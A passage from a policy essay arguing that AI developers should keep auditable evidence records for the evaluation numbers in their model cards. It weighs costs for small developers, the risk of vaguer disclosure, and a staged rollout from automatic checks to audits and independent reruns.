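The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point about companies' promises to outside evaluators. An evaluator could have access to a company and still publish nothing that a reader could assess. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* offers three useful questions: what is the claim, what did the benchmark test, and what shows that the result supports the claim? An evidence record would answer the second question and require the developer to state the claim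 precisely, but it would only supply material for answering the third.

The main reply to Cotra is that records expose bad methods sooner. METR, for example, could criticise the answer options in Anthropic's February survey only because it had seen the questions. Epoch's counts of faulty FrontierMath problems let outsiders judge how far to trust the older scores. These are only two cases, and in both, experts had already chosen to look. But they suggest that records should be required before good methods exist, since researchers need to see how current methods fail to be able to improve them.

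Cotra argues that published evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators as well as the companies. She admits that METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Her position is therefore compatible with compulsory records but not with compulsory pass marks, which would require regulators to decide now which tests matter and what score is safe. A rule could require records for every assessment and leave pass marks until the science improves.

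### Costs, small developers and missing numbers

If a card drew on 300 tests with 5 gigabytes of logs each, storing all the logs would cost about $30 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Staff time would cost more. Explaining the exceptions for 300 numbers, at 20 minutes each, would take 100 hours. A company with $500 million in revenue could afford this, but the work could delay a release if left until the last week. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, which suggests that neither expects the audits to be ruinous.

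Smaller developers would have more trouble with audits than with records. Inspect's automatic logs are as easy for a small company to keep as for a large one. An audit, however, needs computing power and skilled people, and Brundage expects the best audits always to take some money and time. The state laws exempt developers below the revenue threshold from audits and from summarising their risk assessments. A California Assembly committee added a threshold of $100 million to an earlier draft to avoid over-burdening small startups. But a small company can also train a dangerous model. A reasonable compromise would be to require small developers to keep logs and to show them to a regulator only on request.

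Customers could impose the same burden without a new law. Brundage suggests that insurers and corporate buyers take audits into account, and Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US law, including government purchasing law, already provides authority to demand more rigorous evaluation. A government contract could require evidence records next year, while a new statute might take several years. But a small developer that wanted the contract would need the records even if state law exempted it.

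The most serious risk of requiring a record for every published number is that developers would publish fewer numbers. They could replace an exact refusal rate, which can be shown to be wrong, with a claim such as "the model refuses most harmful requests", which is almost impossible to disprove. A ban on false statements already gives developers some reason to be vague, and this requirement would give them more. Safety numbers would probably disappear first, because capability scores help to sell models and companies will keep publishing them.

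Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring developers to create a record for every test their frameworks require, whether or not the result appears in the card. The public version of the record could withhold the score, but it would have to list the test and explain why the score was withheld. Dropping a number from the card would then save the developer no work, and readers would see that it was missing.

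### A staged start

Developers could begin in early 2027 by running the automatic checks on perhaps 20 prominent safety numbers per card and publishing the records. To measure how well the checks work, someone outside the release team could plant errors and publish the share that the checks caught. A drop in corrections after release would also be encouraging, but it is a weaker measure because a company could achieve it by admitting fewer mistakes.

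Later that year, several developers could adopt a common format and a public registry, which New York's office could then write into its rules. The system would be working if an outsider could use one program to read two companies' records and recompute the scores in both, without writing special code for either. It would be failing if most fields were marked "withheld", or if nobody outside the companies had used the records after a year.

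Auditors could start sampling private logs in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. Each audit report should state how many numbers the auditor checked, how many matched and what was wrong with the rest. An overseer could then repeat some of the checks. If auditors kept finding no errors but the overseer found several, the audits would be too lenient.

Independent reruns should come last and cover only the tests that decide whether a developer can release a model, because they cost the most and depend on settled methods. If the published 95% intervals are accurate, about 19 in 20 reruns should differ from the published result by no more than the combined margin of error. At every stage, someone should count the safety numbers in each new card. A sharp fall in that count after a rule took effect would be a reason to change the rule before extending it.
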